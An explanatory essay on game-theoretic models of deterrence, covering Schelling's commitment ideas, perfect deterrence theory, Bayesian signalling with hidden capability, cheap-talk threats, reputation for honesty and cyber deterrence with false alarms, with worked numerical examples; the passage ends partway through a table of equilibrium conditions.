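# Deterrence Games with Signalled Threats and Uncertain Capability

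## The players, the threat and the idea of equilibrium

*Deterrence theory* (Quackenbush, 2010), a survey of the field, defines deterrence roughly as the use of a threat, spoken or not, to persuade someone to leave things as they are. The definition is not limited to governments or nuclear weapons, but most of the formal work concerns states in conflict. This work uses game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what somebody else chooses. The simplest deterrence game has two players. The deterrer wants to avoid an attack and may threaten to respond to one. The adversary decides whether to attack, often without knowing how much the deterrer could do.

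In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the United States sent tanks to hold its position in Berlin, the tanks would burn. "Our rockets will fly automatically," he added. The economist Thomas Schelling retells the scene in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter from 1966, and remarks that Khrushchev may not have had any missiles to launch at Washington at the time. In this example, the Soviet Union was the deterrer and the United States the adversary. The American government had heard the threat and had to decide whether to send the tanks without being sure that the rockets existed, or that Khrushchev would fire them over Berlin if they did.

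### Deterrence, compellence and defence

Schelling coined the word "compellence" for threats meant to make someone act, as opposed to threats meant to stop someone from starting. The two differ in who has to take the initiative. A deterrer sets up the threat and waits, indefinitely if necessary. A government that wants to compel has to start something itself, set a deadline, and keep up the pressure until the other side gives way. Schelling's example is a driver who parks across a road. The other driver decides whether to collide, and can use a threat to clear the way only by going so fast that only the parked driver can prevent the crash.

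The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 began as a case of deterrence and became one of compellence. American warnings against putting missiles in Cuba failed, and President Kennedy then had to get the Soviets to remove them, which is harder than deterring them. The naval blockade suited him because it left the next move to the Soviet ships. Schelling also points out that yielding to a compellent threat is conspicuous. The Soviet government could hardly pretend that it had been about to remove the missiles anyway, whereas a government that refrains from attacking can always say it never meant to attack, and no one can be certain otherwise.

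Defence aims to block an attack, while deterrence aims to make the attack not worthwhile, even if it would succeed. The 7,000 American troops in West Berlin had no hope of stopping the Soviet army, but Schelling writes that they could die in a manner that guaranteed the fighting would not end there. The announcement of the 2005 Nobel Prize in economics, which Schelling shared, lists among his findings that the capability to retaliate can be more useful than the ability to resist.

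As Schelling says in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the threatened harm has to appear to depend on what the adversary does, so a deterrent threat must also carry an assurance that restraint will bring no harm. An adversary who expects to be harmed regardless has no reason to hold back, and may have a reason to strike early.

### Capability, resolve and message

Capability is how much harm the deterrer's response would do. Resolve is how willing the deterrer is to respond, given that capability. The message is what the deterrer says about its response, and in the simplest games it is either explicit or vague.

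Schelling borrows a character from Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, a chemist who walks past the London police with a flask of nitroglycerin in his jacket and a hand on the trigger. The chemist explains that the means to kill are by themselves "absolutely nothing in the way of protection". He is safe because the police believe he would use them. If the flask held water, he would be willing to kill but unable to, and the police would keep the same distance as long as they could not see into the flask.

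The Western powers in Berlin in 1961 were able but unwilling to use force. They had troops there when the Wall went up, but they chose to read their obligations as not requiring force. Schelling thinks the Soviet leaders probably foresaw that choice.

In the autumn of 1950, China was able and willing to fight in Korea but stayed silent at the decisive moment. It had tried to warn the United States against occupying all of North Korea, but the Americans had failed to understand or believe the warnings. Chinese armies then entered Korea in secret and attacked by surprise. This gave them an enormous tactical advantage, but a hidden army cannot deter anyone. Schelling judges that if China wanted to halt the American advance short of the border, the secrecy was probably a mistake, and an early and conspicuous entry might have stopped the advance. Silence does not weaken deterrence when the adversary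 already knows that a country can and will fight, which is why no American government had to announce that it would defend California.

A signal is any word or act that an adversary can observe and that may carry information about the deterrer. It may be cheap talk, a message that does not directly change anyone's payoff, binds no one and cannot be checked. It may instead lower the deterrer's payoff, either whatever happens (a sunk-cost signal) or only if the deterrer backs down after an attack (an audience cost).

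### Why a threat can fail to convince

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) reserves the word "threat" for a declaration that one will do something one "would manifestly prefer not to do" when the moment comes. A householder who says she will call the police on a trespasser is giving a warning, since she would want to call them anyway, but if she says she will shoot, she is making a threat, because she would rather not. Later theorists mostly use "threat" for both, but the distinction matters because it is harder to believe that someone will do what they would prefer not to do.

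A two-step game shows this. The adversary attacks or stays out. If it attacks, the deterrer either concedes or retaliates. The numbers below are invented, and only their order and rough size matter.

| Outcome | Adversary | Deterrer who would rather concede | Deterrer who would rather fight |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attack, then concession | 4 | −4 | −4 |
| Attack, then retaliation | −6 | −8 | −2 |

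Game theorists solve such a game by starting with the last move. Once an attack has happened, the deterrer in the middle column loses 4 by conceding and 8 by retaliating, so it concedes. The adversary can work this out beforehand, so it expects 4 from attacking and 0 from staying out, and it attacks whatever the deterrer has said. The deterrer in the right-hand column would retaliate, because it loses 2 by retaliating and 4 by conceding, so the adversary stays out.

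The Nash equilibrium, the standard solution concept in game theory, does not rule out threats that a player would not want to carry out. It is a combination of strategies, one for each player, in which every player's strategy is the best available against the others'. A strategy here is a complete plan, including replies to moves that are never made. In the middle column, it is a Nash equilibrium for the adversary to plan to stay out and the deterrer to plan to retaliate against any attack. Staying out is the adversary's best reply to the deterrer's plan, and the deterrer loses nothing by planning to retaliate, since no attack occurs. Reinhard Selten's stricter concept, subgame perfection, requires each player's plan to be optimal from every decision point onward, including points that play never reaches. In this column, only attack followed by concession meets that requirement. The Royal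 Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005) credits Schelling's work on credible commitment with inspiring Selten's refinement.

Schelling's remedy is for the deterrer to change its own payoffs before the adversary moves. A general who burns the bridge behind his troops can no longer retreat, and the enemy must take that into account. The deterrer can also commit itself less completely by attaching a penalty to conceding, such as public disgrace. The penalty must be large enough to make conceding worse than retaliating, which in the middle column means more than 4. With a penalty of 3, the deterrer would lose 7 by conceding and 8 by retaliating, so it would still concede, and the penalty would only add to its loss.

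Another remedy is to threaten a risk of retaliation. A deterrer that would never order retaliation might still start a process that could get out of its control, which Schelling calls a threat that leaves something to chance. If retaliation follows an attack with probability r, the adversary expects 4(1 − r) − 6r from attacking, which is negative when r exceeds 0.4, so retaliation need not be certain to deter an attack.

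### Classical and perfect deterrence theory

Theorists disagree about how often a deterrer would really rather concede than fight. Those who developed what its critics call classical deterrence theory, most of them writing about nuclear war, assumed that conflict is the worst outcome for everybody. On that assumption, every deterrer would rather concede, so no threat of retaliation is credible in itself, and the theorist has to find some device, either commitment or chance, to make the threat work.

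The political scientist Frank Zagare and the mathematician Marc Kilgour rejected the assumption. In their perfect deterrence theory, set out in 2000, some states would rather fight than concede and some would not. Credibility is therefore a variable, and a threat is credible when the state making it would find it rational to carry it out. (What they call a credible threat is close to what Schelling called a warning.) In *Perfect Deterrence Theory*, Zagare charges the classical school with inconsistency because it has to treat states as rational when threats deter them and irrational when they threaten mutual destruction. He is a party to the dispute, but the two-step game supports him on fixed commitments, since a deterrer that would rather not retaliate will break its promise to do so when someone tests it.

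The charge has less force against threats that leave something to chance. Robert Powell, whom Quackenbush counts among the classical theorists, showed that such threats can deter in an equilibrium that passes Selten's test. Quackenbush replies that these threats depend on the possibility of accidental war. The stock example is the outbreak of the First World War, but the historian Marc Trachtenberg found little evidence that events in July 1914 ran out of control. This is a fair point about 1914 but weak evidence against the mechanism. One war begun by decision does not show that leaders in a nuclear crisis would judge the risk of accidental war too low to deter them.

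Zagare separates credibility from capability. He calls a threat capable if the adversary would rather keep the status quo than attack and suffer the response. Capability is necessary for deterrence, almost by definition, but credibility is not. Zagare shows this by adding a third step to the game, in which the adversary, having met resistance, either holds firm or backs down. If the adversary would back down, even a deterrer that dreads open conflict can safely resist. The adversary, expecting to be humiliated, never makes its demand, so deterrence succeeds even though the deterrer would have conceded rather than fight.

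When credibility varies from one state to the next, an adversary may not know which kind of state it faces. This is the main reason that private information, meaning facts about one player that the other does not know, became so important in the study of deterrence.

### Types, priors and Bayes's rule

John Harsanyi showed in the 1960s how to model such ignorance in a game. Chance moves first and assigns each player a type. Each player learns their own type but knows only how probable each of the other player's possible types is.

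The hidden fact may be resolve, as in the table, or capability. In the capability version, the deterrer is either strong or weak, and both types respond to any attack. A strong response leaves the adversary at −6, while a weak one does so little harm that the adversary still gets 4. If p is the adversary's probability that the deterrer is strong, attacking is worth 4(1 − p) − 6p, so the adversary attacks whenever p is below 0.4, its attack cut-off. In general, an adversary that gains g against a weak deterrer and loses h against a strong one has a cut-off of g/(g + h). The calculation is the same as for a threat that leaves something to chance, because the adversary's expected payoff depends on how likely the painful response is, not on whether the uncertainty comes from chance or from its own ignorance.

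The adversary's probability before it observes a signal is its prior, and the probability afterwards is its posterior. Bayes's rule leads from one to the other. If strong deterrers make an explicit threat with probability s and weak ones with probability w, the posterior after an explicit threat is

ps / (ps + (1 − p)w).

Suppose 30 of 100 deterrers are strong and 70 are weak, so that the prior probability of facing a strong one is 0.3 and the adversary would attack. If 90% of the strong deterrers and 30% of the weak ones threaten explicitly, 27 strong and 21 weak deterrers make threats. The posterior after a threat is therefore 27/48, or about 0.56, and the adversary stays out. Only 3 of the 52 deterrers who remain vague are strong, so the posterior after a vague statement falls to about 0.06.

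If the weak type had threatened as often as the strong type, the posterior would have stayed at 0.3 and the threat would have changed nothing. However fierce its wording, a threat changes the adversary's belief only if the two types send it at different rates. The posteriors, weighted by how often each message occurs, always average to the prior, so the more an explicit threat raises the adversary's belief that the sender is strong, the more a vague message must lower it.

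### Equilibrium when the type is hidden

The example took the frequencies of nine in ten and three in ten as given. In a game, the deterrers choose these frequencies based on how they expect the adversary to react, and the adversary reacts based on how it expects them to choose. Subgame perfection is of little help here, because the adversary has to act without knowing which type of deterrer it faces. It cannot work out its best move just by considering the rest of the game and also needs a belief about the deterrer's type.

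A perfect Bayesian equilibrium therefore consists of strategies and beliefs. Each type of deterrer sends the message that serves it best, given how the adversary will respond. The adversary chooses its best response given its posterior, which follows from the deterrers' actual strategies by Bayes's rule wherever the rule applies.

Such equilibria come in three kinds. In a separating equilibrium, the types send different messages, so the adversary learns which type it faces. For example, the strong type might make an explicit threat and the weak type a vague one. In a pooling equilibrium, both types send the same message and the adversary keeps its prior belief. In a semi-separating equilibrium, every strong deterrer might threaten while some weak ones imitate it, so a threat raises the adversary's estimate that the deterrer is strong without making it certain. A candidate is an equilibrium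 only if neither type would do better by sending the other type's message.

Bayes's rule doesn't determine a belief after a message that no type was expected to send, because applying it would mean dividing zero by zero. The definition lets the adversary believe anything in that case, and this freedom can sustain an equilibrium. Suppose that the prior is 0.6, both types stay vague, and the adversary stays out. Suppose also that the adversary would treat any explicit threat as a weak deterrer's bluff, lower its estimate to 0.1 and attack. Then neither type makes an explicit threat, so the adversary never sees a case that might correct its belief.

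In 1987, In-Koo Cho and David Kreps proposed the intuitive criterion, a way of ruling out such equilibria. If one type would do worse by sending an unexpected message than by keeping to the equilibrium, even under the most favourable response, the adversary should assign that type zero probability after receiving the message. If another type would then gain by sending it, the equilibrium fails. The test requires some difference between the types. If an explicit threat would bring strong and weak types the same losses and the same possible gains, the adversary has no grounds for ruling out either.

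## Free threats when capability is seen and when it is hidden

A free threat can have an effect only through what the adversary infers from it. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova, 2025), a guide to combining game theory with causal reasoning, uses a deterrence game small enough to work through by hand. Chance makes the deterrer strong or weak with equal probability. The deterrer learns its capability and sends an explicit or vague message. The adversary then attacks or refrains.

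| | Strong deterrer | Weak deterrer |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrer's payoff if the adversary attacks | 0 | −1 |
| Deterrer's payoff if the adversary refrains | 1 | 1 |
| Adversary's payoff if it attacks | −1000 | 1 |
| Adversary's payoff if it refrains | −1 | −1 |

The table leaves out the message because it is cheap talk, meaning it affects nobody's payoff. The deterrer makes no decision after an attack. Its capability alone determines how much harm the attacker suffers, so there is no question of whether it would carry out its threat.

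The adversary's payoff of −1 for refraining comes from *From Inference to Influence* (Vonk, 2026), a doctoral thesis that sets out the same game. Any payoff strictly between −1000 and 1 gives the same equilibria, because the adversary still prefers attacking a weak deterrer to refraining, and refraining to attacking a strong one. The calculations below use 0, so the adversary gains 1 by attacking a weak deterrer and loses 1000 by attacking a strong one.

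### When the adversary sees capability

Vonk and colleagues count eight Nash equilibria and describe one, in which a strong deterrer threatens explicitly and a weak one stays vague. In this equilibrium, the adversary refrains if and only if the deterrer is strong, whatever the message. An adversary can follow that rule only if it sees the deterrer's capability directly.

The count of eight fits the same reading. Since the adversary knows which type it faces, each type can be analyzed separately. A strong deterrer sends one of two messages, and the adversary must refrain after that message because it would lose 1000 by attacking. The adversary can plan either response to the other message, since the deterrer already gets its maximum payoff of 1 and has no reason to switch. The two choices of message and two possible plans for the unsent one make four combinations.

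A weak deterrer also has two possible messages, but the adversary attacks after the one the deterrer sends, leaving the deterrer with −1. If the adversary planned to refrain after the other message, the deterrer would send that one instead and get 1. The adversary must therefore plan to attack after both messages, so there are two combinations, one for each message the deterrer could send. Pairing each of these with each of the four combinations for the strong type gives eight equilibria in which no player randomises.

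The game has eight equilibria only if the adversary sees both the message and the capability. If it saw only the message, there would be four. Both types would send the same message, and the adversary would refrain after seeing it but could plan either response to the unsent message. If it saw only the capability, there would also be four, one for each way of assigning messages to types.

In four of the eight equilibria, the adversary plans to attack a strong deterrer that sends the unexpected message. Subgame perfection rules out this plan, as it ruled out the empty promise to retaliate in the two-step game, because the adversary would see that the deterrer was strong and would lose 1000 by attacking.

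In all four remaining equilibria, the adversary leaves strong deterrers alone and attacks weak ones. The equilibria differ only in whether deterrers threaten explicitly only when strong, only when weak, always, or never; otherwise they stay vague. In each case, the strong type gets 1 and the weak type gets −1, for an average of 0. The message has no effect because the adversary already knows the deterrer's type when it receives the message.

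The apparent success of threats depends on who makes them. In the equilibrium that Vonk and colleagues chose, deterrers who threaten explicitly get a payoff of 1 and those who stay vague get −1, so someone who recorded only messages and attacks might easily conclude that explicit threats are highly effective. In the reverse equilibrium, the vague deterrers get 1 and the explicit ones get −1. The average payoff after an explicit threat is 0 if everyone threatens, or if allies force both types to threaten explicitly in the first equilibrium.

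### When the adversary cannot see capability

Suppose now that the adversary hears the message but cannot see the capability behind it. Let L be its loss from attacking a strong deterrer, so that L is 1000 in the original game. The gain from attacking a weak one is 1, so the attack cut-off g/(g + h) becomes 1/(1 + L), and the adversary attacks if it puts the probability of strength below that. (If refraining is worth −1, as in Vonk's thesis, the cut-off doubles to 2/(1 + L).)

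If threats are free, an explicit threat cannot keep the adversary's belief above the cut-off. It seemed to lift the belief that far in the earlier example of Bayes's rule, where strong deterrers threatened more often than weak ones. But the weak deterrers who stayed vague in that example face an attack that they could avoid by threatening too. Once everyone threatens, the adversary returns to its prior belief and attacks.

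The argument does not depend on those numbers. Let a be the probability that the adversary attacks after a given message. A strong deterrer that sends the message expects

1 × (1 − a) + 0 × a = 1 − a,

and a weak one expects

1 × (1 − a) − 1 × a = 1 − 2a.

Both expressions fall as a rises, so both types prefer the message that brings the lower risk of attack. If strong and weak deterrers sent different messages, the adversary could tell them apart. It would never attack after the strong type's message and always attack after the weak type's. The weak type would therefore switch to the strong type's message, so no separating equilibrium exists.

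Partial separation is possible, but only when it doesn't change what the adversary does. With the original loss of 1000, the cut-off is 1/1001. If the prior is one half, and 60% of strong deterrers and 40% of weak ones threaten explicitly, the adversary's posterior probability that the deterrer is strong is 0.6 after an explicit threat and 0.4 after a vague statement. Both are above the cut-off, so the adversary refrains either way and neither type has a reason to change how often it threatens. The political scientist Robert Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, calls such messages informative but not influential.

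Whether the adversary attacks depends only on the prior, unless the prior equals the cut-off. If deterrers use both messages, both must carry the same risk of attack. The posteriors average to the prior, so when the prior is below the cut-off, the posterior after at least one message must also be below the cut-off. The adversary is certain to attack after that message, so it must also be certain to attack after the other. When the prior is above the cut-off, the same reasoning shows that the adversary never attacks.

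The intuitive criterion does not help the strong type either, because a weak deterrer could also gain from an unexpected message. If the adversary is attacking everyone, a threat that prevents the attack raises a weak deterrer's payoff from −1 to 1 but a strong one's only from 0 to 1, so the weak type has more reason to make it.

Two cases show the effect of hiding capability. The first keeps the original loss of 1000 and the prior of one half. Attacking a deterrer of unknown type is then worth 0.5 − 500, or −499.5, so the adversary never attacks and every deterrer gets 1. Deterrers averaged 0 when the adversary could see capability. Strong deterrers got 1 even then, so the whole gain goes to weak ones, which are no longer attacked. Even if only 2 deterrers in 1,000 were strong, the risk of meeting one would keep the adversary from attacking the other 998.

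With a loss of 3 and a prior of 0.2, the cut-off is 0.25 and attacking is worth 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, so the adversary attacks everyone. Strong deterrers get 0 and weak ones −1, for an average of −0.8, compared with −0.6 when the adversary can see capability. This time only the strong deterrers are worse off. The adversary would leave them alone if it knew they were strong, but it has no reason to believe a claim that weak deterrers could make just as easily.

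| | L = 1000, prior 0.5 | L = 3, prior 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack cut-off | 1/1001 | 1/4 |
| Whom the adversary attacks if it sees capability | Weak deterrers | Weak deterrers |
| Whom it attacks if it does not | Nobody | Everybody |
| Deterrer's average payoff, capability seen | 0 | −0.6 |
| Deterrer's average payoff, capability hidden | 1 | −0.8 |
| Adversary's average payoff, capability seen | 0.5 | 0.8 |
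| Adversary's average payoff, capability hidden | 0 | 0.2 |

The adversary does worse without the information in both cases, because it either gives up profitable attacks or makes ruinous ones.

The gain from hiding capability depends on the assumption that chance determines capability. Vonk and colleagues warn that this assumption may be wrong if the deterrer can build up its own capability. The warning matters a good deal when L = 1000, because a deterrer whose capability is hidden gets 1 whether it is strong or weak, so it has no reason to build strength. If every deterrer reasoned that way and the adversary realised it, the adversary would stop believing that they might be strong, and they would all lose the protection that belief gives them.

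### When a threat risks a breach

Governments nevertheless act on free threats. In the autumn of 1876, Russia asked Germany what it would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Germany replied delicately that it could not guarantee its neutrality and that a lasting weakening of Austria would be against German interests. The reply was free to send, and because it went through private channels, the German chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, did not risk his standing with the public at home. Yet from then on Russia expected Germany to support Austria-Hungary. The Russian diplomat Kartsov wrote that his government gave up the idea of declaring war because of Bismarck's warning.

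Trager explains the episode by what Russia might have done next. A free message can be informative when being believed could hurt a liar. He gives the example of an employer hiring a well-paid pilot and a badly paid flight steward. The employer cannot check how many hours an applicant has flown, but an applicant who has never flown has a good reason not to lie, since a successful lie would put them at the controls of a plane. In the game with hidden capability, a weak deterrer has no such reason to be honest. The worst that can happen to it is an attack, and looking strong can only make an attack less likely.

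Trager changes this by giving the adversary more options than attacking or refraining. In his model, the deterrer and the adversary each privately know their own cost of war, which is a matter of resolve. The deterrer first makes a free threat or stays silent. The adversary then decides whether to take some disputed action and whether to prepare for war, for instance by arming, mobilising or finding an ally. Finally, each side decides whether to fight, and either can start the war alone.

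If preparing costs the adversary nothing and changes nothing, Trager proves that a free threat cannot influence the adversary, at least when neither side randomises. Every deterrer wants to look resolved, so all make the same threat. If preparing does improve the adversary's chances, a threat becomes risky. It may persuade the adversary to back down, but an adversary that minds war less may prepare and then attack. A deterrer that dreads war will not run this risk over one issue, while a more resolved deterrer will. The adversary can therefore learn about the deterrer's resolve from the threat.

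His worked example places the disputed issue on a scale from 0 to 1, where the deterrer wants 1 and the adversary wants 0. The status quo is 0.6, and the adversary can shift it to 0.4. The deterrer would win half of its wars against an unprepared adversary but only 30% against a prepared one. Since winning is worth 1, a war with an unprepared adversary is worth 0.5 minus the deterrer's cost of fighting. If an unprepared adversary shifts the status quo to 0.4, the deterrer will therefore fight only if its cost is below 0.1, which is true of 14% of deterrers.

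Adversaries also differ in their losses from fighting. An adversary that prepares has a 70% chance of winning, but preparing uses up 0.2, so war is worth 0.5 to it before subtracting those losses. Backing down is worth 0.4. It therefore prefers a prepared war if its losses from fighting would be below 0.1, which is true of 34% of adversaries. The other 66% back down when the deterrer threatens them.

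Consider a deterrer that would never start a war. If it stays silent, the adversary takes the disputed action and the deterrer ends up with 0.4. If it threatens, it expects

0.66 × 0.6 + 0.34 × (0.3 − c),

where c is its cost of war. This is more than 0.4 when c is below about 0.29. In all, 46% of deterrers threaten, including the 14% who would really fight. A threat thus raises the adversary's estimate that the deterrer would fight from 14% to 31%, and silence lowers it to zero. More than two-thirds of the threats are bluffs, but they still make the adversary back down about two times in three. (Trager prints the deterrer's costs as running from 0.15 to 0.75, but at the odds he gives, nobody in that range would fight. Costs from 0.015 to 0.615 reproduce his percentages.)

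The argument depends on the assumption that an adversary that believes a threat may respond in a way that hurts the deterrer, and that an unresolved deterrer fears this more than a resolved one. Trager gives many examples of such responses. In June 1961, Kennedy and Khrushchev each threatened war over Berlin. Khrushchev then approved most of a secret-service plan to tie down American resources elsewhere, and Kennedy began to think more seriously about a nuclear first strike. After Austria threatened Russia during the Crimean War, Russia worked with France and Sardinia to strip Austria of northern Italy, and it stopped offering generous terms for cooperation in the Balkans. These cases make the first half of the assumption plausible, but they are weaker evidence that an unresolved deterrer fears such responses more.

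It is also unclear how well the idea carries over to capability. Suppose that in the L = 3 game, a deterrer whose threat is believed escapes attack but suffers a breach in relations. Escaping attack is worth 1 to a strong deterrer and 2 to a weak one. For only the strong type to threaten, the harm from the breach must be less than 1 for the strong type and more than 2 for the weak type. If the breach harmed both types equally, it would discourage the strong type first. A weak deterrer might well suffer more from prolonged hostility, but that would have to be shown in each case.

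Even in Trager's own model, free threats convey information only under some conditions. If the adversary is very likely to back down, every deterrer threatens and the adversary learns nothing. If the adversary is very likely to prepare and fight, resolved deterrers prefer to stay silent and catch it unprepared. Trager mentions Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor. If Israel had threatened to bomb the reactor, Iraq would most likely have mobilised its air defences rather than stopped building.

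He explores intermediate cases by varying the highest cost of war an adversary might have, which is 0.85 in the worked example. At 0.775, few deterrers threaten, and a threat raises the adversary's estimate from 14% to 49%. At 0.875, threats are more common and raise the estimate only to 26%. War is still much rarer at 0.875, where its probability is 4%, compared with 14% if the two sides could not communicate. Just above 0.875, free threats abruptly stop conveying information and the probability of war returns to 14%. Making the adversary less willing to fight can therefore make war more likely.

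The model has two further weaknesses. First, like every game of cheap talk, it also has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the adversary ignores all messages and deterrers have no reason to choose them carefully. Trager thinks this equilibrium is less plausible because it would require the least resolved deterrers to copy a threat that they would regret if anyone believed it. That is a reasonable argument for favouring the informative equilibrium, but it does not prove that governments play it. Second, the model fixes how much the adversary can take. Trager acknowledges that if a prepared adversary could take more, it would never need to start a war, and free threats would lose their influence unless the players cared about risk.

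### When a bluffer loses its credibility

Anne Sartori (2002), in *The Might of the Pen*, also treats diplomacy as cheap talk, but the states in her model meet repeatedly, in different situations each time. A state caught bluffing finds it harder to communicate in the near future and is less likely to get what it wants. A state that wants to be believed in later disputes may therefore tell the truth now, even when a lie would help.

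The reputation at stake is for honesty rather than toughness, so a deterrer can keep it without fighting over everything. When weak, the deterrer stays vague and accepts a loss so that the adversary will believe its threats later, when it is strong.

The L = 3 game roughly illustrates how demanding this is for the deterrer. (The numbers here are illustrative and do not come from Sartori's model. Her entry on MIT's *Research & Publications* page warns that the article's mathematics contains typos and refers readers to the appendix of her book.) Suppose the same deterrer plays many rounds. It is strong with probability 0.2 in each round, and everyone learns its capability afterward. As long as the adversary trusts it, the deterrer threatens explicitly only when strong, and the adversary attacks only when it hears a vague message. The deterrer's average payoff is then −0.6 a round. If the adversary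 catches it bluffing and starts ignoring its messages, the adversary attacks every time, and the average falls to −0.8.

Being believed is thus worth 0.2 a round, because it spares the deterrer an attack in the one round in five when it is strong. A successful bluff is worth 2 at once, since a weak deterrer gets 1 when it would have got −1. The deterrer must therefore expect to lose the equivalent of at least ten rounds of credibility, or bluffing pays. If the adversary never forgives a bluff, and the deterrer values each round at a fraction δ of the one before, honesty requires

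0.2 × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 2,

or δ of at least 10/11, about 0.91. If only half of all bluffs come to light, δ must be at least 20/21, about 0.95. A short spell of disbelief would not be enough in this example, though it might be in a game where credibility was worth more.

Reputation can discourage bluffing only if the deterrer's situation changes from one dispute to the next. A permanently weak deterrer would never have an honest threat to make, so it would lose nothing by spoiling its reputation. Adversaries must also be able to discover bluffs. In the example, they learn the deterrer's capability after each round, but in real disputes nobody tests a threat that works, so a successful bluff may never be discovered.

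A reputation for honesty does not always help the deterrer. With L = 1000 and a prior of one half, an honest deterrer would get an average of 0, because the adversary would attack whenever the deterrer admitted to being weak. A deterrer that nobody believed would get 1 every time, so the fear of losing credibility could not keep the deterrer honest. Reputation can make free threats informative in the L = 3 game, where the strong type needs to distinguish itself, but not in the L = 1000 game, where hidden capability already protects both types.

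Sartori and Trager both explain why a deterrer might not bluff, but in Sartori's account it fears being caught, while in Trager's it fears being believed. That difference ought to show up in what leaders worried about at the time. Trager accepts that states care about their reputations, but he doubts that this explains 1876, when Germany's reply was so guarded that going back on it would hardly have counted as breaking its word. Bismarck worried in a diplomatic circular that even a tacit threat might drive the tsar into alliances that would harm both countries. Russia did eventually ally with France, Germany's main rival, but only about fifteen years later and after several more quarrels with Berlin.

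## Free threats when the deterrer may not know who attacked

In 1998, the US Department of Defense found intruders in military computer networks while preparing for possible action in Iraq. The attacks came through Abu Dhabi. Investigators first blamed Iraq, and the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, but the culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) uses the case to illustrate misidentification, one of three mistakes a deterrer can make about an attack.

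The other two are detection failures and false alarms. The Stuxnet worm damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear facility for more than a year while the Iranians blamed faulty parts, bad engineering or domestic sabotage. In 2018, the Democratic National Committee told the FBI that Russian hackers seemed to be after its voter database, but the intruders were hackers whom the Michigan Democratic Party had hired to simulate a Russian attack.

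Cyber capability is also hard to prove. Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2019), in *Insight on the Strategy of Cyber Deterrence Through Game Theory*, point out that using a cyber weapon risks making it useless, since the other side may repair the flaw it exploits. Governments can announce that they have such weapons, as France did in its 2019 cyber strategy, but they can seldom let anyone check. Their announcements are therefore close to cheap talk, and the deterrer may not know whether it has been attacked or by whom.

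### A game with false alarms

The three researchers, all at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, describe a game with these features in a working paper, *Deterrence and Cheap Talk* (2019). Chance makes the deterrer strong with probability p and weak otherwise. The researchers suggest that capability might rise and fall as hackers discover software flaws and vendors repair them. The deterrer then says that it is strong or that it is weak, and it can send either message for free, whether or not it is true. The adversary hears the message and either attacks or refrains.

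The deterrer does not see whether the adversary attacked. It gets an alarm with probability d if there was an attack and with a lower probability f if there was none. It then decides whether to retaliate, and it may do so even without an alarm.

| | Adversary's payoff | Deterrer's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Attack, retaliation | 1 − c | r − 1 |
| Attack, no retaliation | 1 | −1 |
| No attack, retaliation | −v | −w |
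| No attack, no retaliation | 0 | 0 |

Here c is the harm that retaliation does to an attacker, v is the harm it does to an innocent adversary, and w is the deterrer's loss from a mistaken retaliation. The benefit of correct retaliation, r, lies between 0 and 1, so the deterrer would always rather avoid an attack than suffer and punish one. Welburn and colleagues suggest that retaliation might benefit the deterrer by stopping an attack in progress, satisfying political pressure or building a reputation. A strong deterrer has a higher c and r than a weak one.

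The example below uses d = 0.9, f = 0.3 and v = w = 1. The strong type has c = 3 and r = 0.9, and the weak type has c = 1.6 and r = 0.7. The prior probability of strength is 0.2.

### When everyone knows the deterrer's capability

Suppose first that everyone knows the deterrer is strong. If the adversary never attacked, every alarm would be false, the deterrer would ignore them all, and the adversary could attack safely. If the adversary always attacked, the deterrer would always retaliate, and the adversary would do better to refrain, losing 1 instead of 2. Neither player can stick to one action, so both randomise, each at a rate that leaves the other indifferent between its options.

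Retaliation is worth the risk to the deterrer if the probability of a real attack is at least w/(r + w), or about 53%. By Bayes's rule, an alarm produces exactly that belief when the adversary attacks with probability

fw / (dr + fw) = 0.3/1.11, or about 27%.

The deterrer retaliates after an alarm with probability 1/(dc − fv), or about 42%, and never retaliates without one. The adversary then loses 0.125 on average whether it attacks or not. No threat can bring the attack rate to zero as long as there are false alarms, but the attack rate falls towards zero as the false-alarm rate f does.

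In this example, a deterrer known to be weak cannot prevent attacks by always retaliating. The adversary then gets −0.6 by attacking and −1 by refraining, so it attacks, as Schelling's point about assurance would suggest. Constant attack and constant retaliation therefore form an equilibrium. The weak deterrer can also retaliate more selectively, which allows two other equilibria, one in which the adversary attacks 32% of the time and one in which it attacks 91% of the time.

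### Why some claims of strength carry information

Welburn and colleagues prove that the two types never separate completely. In the example, an adversary convinced that the deterrer was strong would attack 27% of the time. A weak deterrer that claimed strength and never retaliated would then lose 0.27. It would lose at least 0.30 by admitting weakness in any of the three equilibria just described, so it would lie. With other numbers, a strong deterrer may instead want to pass for weak to draw attacks that it can profitably punish.

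That second temptation does not arise in the simple game, where free messages failed because both types wanted as few attacks as possible. Here, a deterrer that retaliates regardless of alarms gets a payoff of −w + a(r + w − 1), where a is the probability of attack. If r + w is greater than 1, this payoff rises with the attack rate, because more of the retaliation hits a guilty adversary. A weak deterrer can therefore be indifferent between a message that brings few attacks and one that brings many.

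This makes a semi-separating equilibrium possible. Strong deterrers always claim strength, and weak ones sometimes do. After a claim of strength, both types retaliate with or without an alarm. After an admission of weakness, the deterrer retaliates only after alarms, and not after all of them. The working paper's Proposition 5 lists six conditions for this equilibrium, and the example meets them all. (The subscripts H and L stand for the strong and weak types.)

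| Condition | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| cL < 1 + v | The adversary would attack a weak deterrer that always retaliated | 1.6 < 2 |
| d·cL − f·v > 1 | It would not attack one that retaliated after every alarm and only then | 1.14 > 1 |
| f < d·rL + f·w < 1 | A weak deterrer that retaliates only after alarms loses by more attacks (upper limit) | 0.3 < 0.93 < 1 |
| rL + w > 1 | A weak deterrer that always retaliates gains by more attacks | 1.7 > 1 |
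| p/(1 − p) < (1 + v − cL)/(cH − 1 − v) | The prior is below the attack cut-off | 0.25 < 0.4 |
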